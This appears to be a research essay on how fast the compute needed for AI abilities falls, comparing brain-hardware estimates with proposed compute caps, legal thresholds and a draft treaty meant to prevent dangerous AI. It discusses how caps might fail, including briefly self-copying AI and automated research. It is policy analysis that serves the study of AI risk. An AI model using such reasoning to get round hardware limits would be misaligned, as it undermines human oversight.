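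Density also depends on what the tests measure. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, some very obscure. If the densing law held for facts, newer models would have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month over older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models, the gain was about 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The likely reason is that facts take up space. A model cannot work out the year a university opened, so it has to store it. Picking one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits of information whatever the model's design, and models seem to hold only 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By contrast, one general procedure can solve many reasoning problems, and Li accepts that newer models fit more reasoning ability into each parameter. This comes from a single preprint, but if it is right, a small model can become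 much better at reasoning without knowing more facts. The limit matters less for a model that can look facts up.

### Ability for a given amount of training compute

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as its GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares this improvement with how scores rose with compute in older GPT models, and calculates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, or 32 to 3,125 over five years.

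The most quoted estimate based on many models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, needed a scale that covers both weak and strong models, because any one test is too hard for some and too easy for others. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and calculated an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each test. They then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* and the quality of its methods *b*:

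*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability extra compute adds. To estimate it, they used three families of Llama models, since models in the same family share their data and design and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep *C* the same when *b* rises by that much, a developer can divide *F* by

*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

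The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls by a factor of about 6 each year, but this estimate depends heavily on *k*. The factor is 4 using Llama 2 and 20 using Llama 3.1. It is higher for Llama 3.1 because extra compute seemed to add less ability in that family, so better methods would account for more of the progress. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

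The same figures imply that ability on fixed compute rises by about 0.3 points a year. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart on this scale. At that rate, closing the gap with better methods alone would have taken about three and a half years. OpenAI took less than two and a half, using both better methods and more compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a score falls after a model first reaches it. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median slope, and by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average.

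The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from about 2× to 30,000× per year, and the steepest covers only seven months. In the comments, Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that results this scattered meant the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced most of the effect. When the post's author ran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×, and Shah withdrew his objection about the two models.

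Shah still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on these tests. But he agreed that a threefold annual fall is too low an estimate for catching up. His own forecast for matching one recent DeepSeek model implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year.

### Three years at different rates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the compute needed to match it in three years would be:

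| Fall per year | Fall in three years | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |

After three years, the highest and lowest results in the table differ by a factor of about 150. Ho and colleagues' range starts at a rate of 1, at which the compute needed wouldn't fall at all. This uncertainty makes it hard to say how long a compute cap would work. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that falling compute needs will undermine such limits, and it cites rates from 3 to 60.

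Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. A developer catching up knows that the goal is possible, can often read how others reached it, and can train on the leading model's answers. The first developer to reach it has none of these advantages and may use a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. Ho and colleagues studied the most capable models and excluded those they knew had learned from larger models, so they should find slower progress than MIRI did.

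The 3-times figure is for an earlier period and covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later training on reasoning and following instructions. After comparing the estimates, Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with a likely range of 2 to 50. I trust the range more than that best guess.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

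Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. They say they lacked the data to check this.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with methods from different years. They compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the design that most language models used before 2017. In the smallest comparison, at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach the same performance. At a more demanding level, it needed 29 times less.

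They then extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. At that scale, all the improvements since 2012 together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this reduction came from switching to Transformers and from better balancing model size against the amount of training text, both of which help more as models grow. Each of the other changes they tested cut compute by less than a factor of 2.

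This can make it look as if methods are improving when they aren't. Suppose a new design cuts the compute a small model needs by a factor of 10, and the saving doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If developers then scale up a thousandfold, the saving grows to a factor of 80. A researcher comparing their results with the old design would report steady progress, although nobody had invented anything since. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the recent Transformers improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with a standard Transformer.

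However, the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend over about five orders of magnitude. Nobody has spent years learning to train huge LSTMs, so their true performance at that scale is unknown. Estimates of how much compute the Transformer saves also differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a factor of about 7, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10 to 50 at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation gives 352 for an early Transformer.

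If many gains depend on scale, better methods may eventually stop helping on fixed hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which capability is training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute at 100, raising quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about spider-sized brains.

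The same paper gives a reason to expect more progress than this. Most AI research has looked for methods that suit ever larger models, because developers could keep buying more chips. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If researchers had to work with fixed compute, they might find methods better suited to it, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if all the gains come from scale.

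### Better training data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of better data from those of better design. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

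The nearest human equivalent of better data is better schooling. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the text that helps models most. If the same holds at larger scales, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is more like the mathematician's years of study than any difference in her brain's wiring.

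Changing both the data and the recipe improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, well below the other estimates. This is probably too low for large models, since many design changes help mainly at scale or make large training runs possible. But careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from poorer text too. The tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and different tests might have favoured different data.

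The cost of matching GPT-2 has also fallen by a factor of about 600. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training it in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to tuning the software to the chips, 5 to better learning algorithms and 8 to better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is a factor of 100 in seven years, or a little under 2 times a year. The breakdown is guesswork, and the post's author admits to having no experience of training language models.

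### Small models that learn from large ones

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which AI researchers call distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, learned from BERT and kept 97% of its performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute.

This is a 33-fold improvement in efficiency only if we leave out the compute used to train BERT, which had to come first. Training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone. Distillation lets a developer copy a large model's abilities into any number of small ones with little compute for each, but it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same ability on the small budget alone.

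Human teaching works in a similar way. A student can learn in a week a theorem that took its discoverer ten years, but this doesn't mean the student's brain is 500 times as efficient. When we compare what two people can do, we also leave out the thinking that other people put into their textbooks.

It is uncertain how much of AI's measured progress comes from distillation, partly because developers don't always say how they trained a model. For example, gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model, which would make its comparison with GPT-3 less equal than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation is the main reason small models have become so much better. However, Xiao and colleagues found that distilled models usually had a lower density than the originals.

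These claims conflict less than they seem to, because density is based on parameter count, not training compute. DistilBERT cut training compute by 97% but parameters by only 40%. Ho and colleagues also still found a rate of about 6 after trying to exclude distilled models. If they succeeded in excluding them, distillation can't explain all of the progress.

### More computation per answer

Since late 2024, many of the best models have been reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for a 100-token answer, it uses about 50 times as much computation as it would for the answer alone. Early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites.

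This is an improvement in method, because the older models couldn't make good use of the extra time. But the comparison is no longer on equal hardware. A model with long working may beat one without it because it has more time, as a student with four hours beats one with five minutes. The benefit of extra tokens also tends to shrink, as it does with extra search in chess, so each further gain in score takes several times as many tokens.

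The cost of reaching a fixed score is a fairer test, and it has fallen. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (uncertainty range 1.5 to 6.8) among open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Price is only a stand-in for computation, but any company can sell access to an open model, so competition should keep prices fairly close to costs.

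### How much compute explains in models and in people

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Even among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

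In their data, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a 41-fold advantage multiplies them by about 3.6. With the same training compute, if the less efficient model scores 50%, the more efficient one scores 78%.

Models on equal hardware therefore differ a lot, as people do. Some of the gap may come from specialization, since a model built for one kind of task can do badly on a general exam.

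But AI models also differ far more in hardware than people do in brain size. The model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th. Given an SD of 10% in brain size, a brain at the 95th percentile is only about 1.4 times as large as one at the 5th.

Compute can therefore explain much more of the difference between models than brain size can between people. It accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among those from major developers, whereas brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the most capable models' performance to compute. The training compute of the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold during the period they studied, while improvements in method that all developers shared contributed a factor of only 7.5. But their data end in March 2025 and so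 include few reasoning models.

If compute varied as little among models as size does among brains, compute would seem not to matter. Its spread on a logarithmic scale would be about 22 times narrower than it is now. Compute's share of the variation would then fall from 32% to about 0.1%, according to the formula for how a narrower range weakens a correlation. This figure is rough because it assumes that everything else about the models would vary as much as before.

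Compute would still affect any one model as much as before. Cutting a model's training compute to a thousandth would lower its score from 80% to about 27%.

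## What the human case implies for limits on AI hardware

A compute cap is a legal or agreed upper limit on the compute or chips that an AI developer may use. Because models trained with far less compute do much worse, a cap would hold AI back at first. It is less clear how low the cap would have to be to prevent dangerous systems. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests that one Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly safe, and that the ten largest supercomputers could almost certainly run a very powerful AI. Nobody can calculate a safe number of chips the way nuclear engineers can calculate how much uranium is safe to keep in one place.

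The brain is a useful reference point between those extremes because it is the only hardware we know can support everything a person can work out.

### What differences between people add

Any one brain shows that 20 W is enough for human reasoning. Comparing people also shows that this is enough even for the best human reasoning, and that ability can vary greatly while power hardly changes.

Von Neumann's brain used about as much power as an average person's, so no cap on power could allow the average brain but rule out his. If hardware alone determined ability, a regulator could set a cap that allowed AI systems as able as an average person but not ones as able as von Neumann.

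Max H. goes further, concluding that about 8 billion living people prove that 20 W is enough for lethally dangerous thought. But few people are very dangerous on their own. Von Neumann helped design the atomic bomb as part of a project that employed more than 100,000 people. An AI that could copy itself would need colleagues less, but each copy would need its own hardware, which a cap could limit.

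An engineer who knows that a mind as capable as von Neumann's is possible still doesn't know how to build one, or even how to build an average human mind. The human case also isn't direct evidence about chips, so comparing them with brains requires an estimate of how much computation a brain does.

### The hardware to run a human-level system

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. He concluded in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do anything the brain can do, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

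He put the most weight on a method that counts signals between neurons:

- a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses
- each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second
- modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Other estimates scale up models of the retina to the whole brain. A simple model gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second, while more detailed models give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

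Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its rated speed and draws up to 700 W. On Carlsmith's figures, running a human-level system would take:

| FLOP per second | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | a hundredth of one | 7 W |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 W |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kW |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 MW |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it is about 35 times as energy-efficient as the H100. The gap is smaller for newer chips that use less precise numbers. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts current hardware at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 100 W.

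The H100 comparison doesn't show that anyone can run a human mind on one chip today. Carlsmith compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough for a bridge of that kind. But fewer might do, and someone who knows the number may still not know how to build the bridge.

Differences between people hardly affect the estimate. The mathematician and her reader have roughly the same number of synapses, so Carlsmith's method gives them about the same figure. Even a 10% difference would be tiny compared with the estimate's range, which spans a factor of 10,000. A chip that could run the reader's mind could probably run the mathematician's too, given the right software.

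Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks less hardware would be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper limit on the computing power AGI needs, and gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer from 2023 could run a system as capable as John von Neumann at human speed. Its graphics card, an RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

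His main reason is that software doesn't have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far longer. Similarly, one programmer needed a 3 GHz computer to reproduce a 1990 games console almost perfectly, although the console ran at about 3 MHz. Less faithful programs had run the same games on 25 MHz machines.

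Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses needed one byte, the brain would need 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s. For this reason, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that training human-level AI would take about 1,000 chips rather than one. Byrnes replies that the brain uses its synapses wastefully and may store less than 10 gigabytes of useful information. His card could read all of that 100 times per second.

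Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. That much information would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and even if it did, the card could read through it only ten times per second. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate because he thought a mind probably uses only a little of what it knows at any moment. But the correction shows how easily the estimated hardware requirement could rise from one chip to several.

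### A human upbringing in FLOP

Running a system is only part of the cost, because someone has to train it first. A person of about 30 has lived for roughly 10⁹ seconds, so the calculation for a human upbringing is

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Forethought uses the same figure. Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would put it anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶.

Some laws already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act does so above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier AI above 10²⁶. Developers may exceed these thresholds if they meet the duties. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would instead ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring above 10²².

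| Training compute | FLOP | Relative to a human upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 100 times |
| GPT-4 (outside estimates) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 10 times |
| Ban in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | equal |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | a third |
| Monitoring in the draft treaty | 10²² | a hundredth |

If AI systems could learn as efficiently as people, a developer could train one as capable as the mathematician without reaching either legal threshold. The treaty's ban would be set at about the right level only if Carlsmith's central estimate is correct. If the true figure is 10²², a developer could train a hundred such systems with the compute the treaty allows for one run.

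The figure for the compute used in a human upbringing is about the same for an Einstein as for anyone else of the same age, and it leaves out everything the brain inherits. Evolution shaped the design of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while an AI developer has to supply the design as well as the training. In 2022, Google trained its PaLM language model on about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the figure for a human upbringing. PaLM could not replace a research mathematician, so that much compute was not sufficient with the methods of that time.

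Max H. therefore expects the necessary cap to fall as methods improve. He suggests that limits on unlicensed computing power probably need to be well below the compute of GPT-4 or even GPT-3. His example of a strict enough policy is that of a fictional civilization that keeps its public chips at about a 1980s level.

How long a lower cap delays a given ability depends on how fast methods improve. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold each year, every tenfold cut in the cap delays it by about 2.1 years. If it falls 16-fold, the delay is ten months. Going from California's threshold to the treaty's ban, a hundredfold cut, would delay the ability by between 20 months and just over four years. The cap would therefore have to be lowered regularly, and after enough cuts it would start to affect ordinary computers.

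Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on chips mainly affects how long training takes. The draft treaty would require monitoring for clusters larger than 16 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 would need about a month. A small group outside the system could still train on fewer chips, but it would have to wait years to find out whether a large run had worked.

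### Room to learn better than people do

A cap that allows less compute than a human upbringing would be safe only if AI couldn't learn much more efficiently than people. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), think it could. They list seven possible sources of improvement:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
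| More training data for a brain-sized system | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between systems | 3 to 10 times |

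Multiplying the low figures gives about 10⁴, and multiplying the high ones gives about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap.

Human variation accounts for at most one of those powers. The reasoning is that combining the best mutations, and adding more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. But IQ points are ranks, so no known formula converts 100 of them into a factor of 3 or 10. Leaving out human variation would hardly change the estimate.

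The largest item, more training data, depends on Chinchilla scaling, a rule that language models should be trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Under this rule, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data, but a person who takes in one per second gets only about 10⁹ in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller system with more data could match a person while using 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. Byrnes doubts that the rule applies even roughly, because the cortex learns so differently from a language model.

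Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 4 to 10 powers of ten means that the same compute could produce a much more capable system. It does not mean that human-level AI needs only 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ FLOP, the result of subtracting those powers from 10²⁴. The estimate is a problem for a cap near 10²⁴ FLOP, because it implies that systems below the cap could be far more capable than people. It implies much less for a cap many powers of ten lower.

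They call this part of their work a massive remaining uncertainty. They also note that the gains would be much larger than any seen so far. The biggest improvement in training efficiency they cite is a factor of 100 over three years, for training a model to match GPT-2.

### Cannell's case that brains are already efficient

Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, argues that there is far less room to improve on the brain's energy efficiency than Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky had said that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows.

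Yudkowsky's number is easy to reproduce. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 W gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy an ordinary computer needs to erase one bit. According to Forethought, it would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, which is 600,000 times as many as the brain gets.

Cannell says the comparison misuses the limit. A synapse does something closer to a multiplication than to flipping a switch, and moving signals around the brain also takes energy. Allowing for both, he thinks the brain is close to the best energy efficiency any conventional computer could reach. Chip makers are running out of ways to shrink their circuits, and the brain still has an advantage over their chips.

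He makes a similar claim about software. In his view, the basic method of intelligence isn't hard to find, and ability depends mostly on how much computation goes into learning. Humans overtook other primates because a brain three times as large and a childhood three times as long, helped by some design adjustments, gave them about ten times as much training. He therefore expects human-level AI to need roughly GPT-4's training compute, and superintelligence to need far more.

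If Cannell is right, caps on AI hardware should work well. The draft treaty's ban starts at about one-twentieth of GPT-4's compute, and better algorithms alone couldn't do much to close that gap.

His critics replied that an AI doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Even if no computer can be more energy-efficient than the brain, a developer can build one the size of a factory and run it on a power station. Birds fly further than jets on the same energy, but jets are faster and carry more. Cannell accepted that energy wouldn't be a tight constraint on early human-level AI.

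This is a good reply to the claim that efficiency limits make AI safe, but a weak argument against compute caps, because a cap would prevent anyone from filling a factory with chips.

The human case raises a different problem for Cannell because people differ greatly in what they achieve with their brains' operations, even though energy per operation may be near its limit in every healthy brain. When a reader cited von Neumann as proof that a brain can be orders of magnitude more productive without using much more energy, Cannell denied that von Neumann was evidence of this. He may be right about the size of the gap, since much of von Neumann's advantage could have come from what he learned. But a physical limit on energy per operation doesn't limit how much a better method could do with the same number of operations.

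### A powerful AI on a gaming card

Byrnes makes the strongest claim about small hardware in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He predicts that developers will eventually be able to train human-level AI, not just run it, on something like one gaming card. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. If PaLM is the comparison, that is about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 roughly a year at full speed, or 25 of them about two weeks.

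This would put the training below every threshold in the table, including the treaty's threshold for monitoring. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people or groups could do the training once the method was known. Knowing where all the large data centres are and what they run would then help only slightly.

He bases this on the design of the brain, which he thinks contains a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the genome. The same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets. He also mentions the gap between geniuses and other people, but only as one of several signs that a brain-like AI could go well beyond the human level.

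Byrnes doesn't expect language models to get there, however much compute they use. Since he wrote, they have learned to solve most of a set of research-level mathematics problems, so his view of their limits looks less secure. But those models used enormous amounts of compute, so their success doesn't refute his claim about the brain.

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method if it existed. Byrnes agrees that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but says they happen. For example, people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. The brain also proves that at least one learning method remains undiscovered, though it doesn't prove that the method is simple or that it would run efficiently on a graphics card.

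Another objection is that the first human-level systems will be so inefficient, as new technology often is, that they will barely run on the largest clusters. A cap would then block the first systems even if later ones could run on a laptop. Byrnes answers that researchers do many more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a small group could find the new method first. He gives no evidence that this is more likely than the alternative.

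His numbers are guesses, as he says, and too uncertain to show that hardware caps would fail. But if a method that needs so little computing power exists, a cap works only until someone finds it.

### Searching for the method under a cap

Evolution's search took more computation than any developer could repeat. In a 2020 draft report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems that had ever lived performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. That is 10¹⁷ times as much as one human upbringing and 10¹⁵ times as much as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

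Developers don't have to repeat evolution's search, because they can plan, read each other's papers and study brains. Max H. argues that the task can't be harder than what evolution managed by trial and error. He adds that our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, so evolution either already had most of the method or found the rest quickly. This suggests that the last step was short. But an upper limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP is too high to show whether researchers need five more years or a hundred. Differences between people don't show this either, since people would differ however hard it was to design a better brain.

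The best argument for caps is that they also slow the search itself, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The forecast *AI 2027* asked AI researchers how much slower their work would be with a tenth of the compute, and they answered about 40%. At that rate, five years of progress would take a little over eight.

Davidson and Houlden use a formula that gives a similar result. It makes the rate of progress depend on research labour *L* and compute for experiments *C*:

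rate ∝ (*L*^0.5 × *C*^0.5)^0.6

Cutting *C* to a tenth multiplies the rate by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. A second version of the formula in the same paper applies the 0.6 only to the number of researchers and gives a multiplier of about 0.3. The agreement with the survey is modest support, since Davidson and Houlden partly assumed these exponents.

Image recognition also provides some evidence. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition programs doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of ability and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden suggest that researchers made some of the faster gains by finding methods for ever larger hardware. If so, progress on hardware of a fixed size would be a little over half as fast as Epoch AI found.

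In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use four AI companies' records to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Extra researchers could do so in one version of their model, but mostly couldn't in another that accounted for the increasing compute needed for experiments at the largest scale. On this evidence, a hardware cap would probably slow research, but nobody knows by how much.

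A limit on the size of one training run would slow the search much less than a limit on the total number of chips, because a company could still use all its chips for small experiments. The limit on run size would mainly prevent researchers from testing methods that work only at large scale. Byrnes worries most about researchers who test new ideas on toy models and publish their code, and neither limit would affect them much. To address this, the draft treaty also restricts some research into better methods, which would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

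Automated research could eventually outweigh these delays. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. In their model, this makes progress about 15 times as fast, even with no increase in compute for experiments. That speedup is much larger than the slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute.

But they assume that training such a system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times California's threshold and 10,000 times the limit in the draft treaty. Running it would also take a lot of hardware. If a company with 1,000 researchers ran 30 copies of each at 30 times human speed, the copies would do as much thinking as 900,000 people. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each person, that would need about 900,000 H100s.
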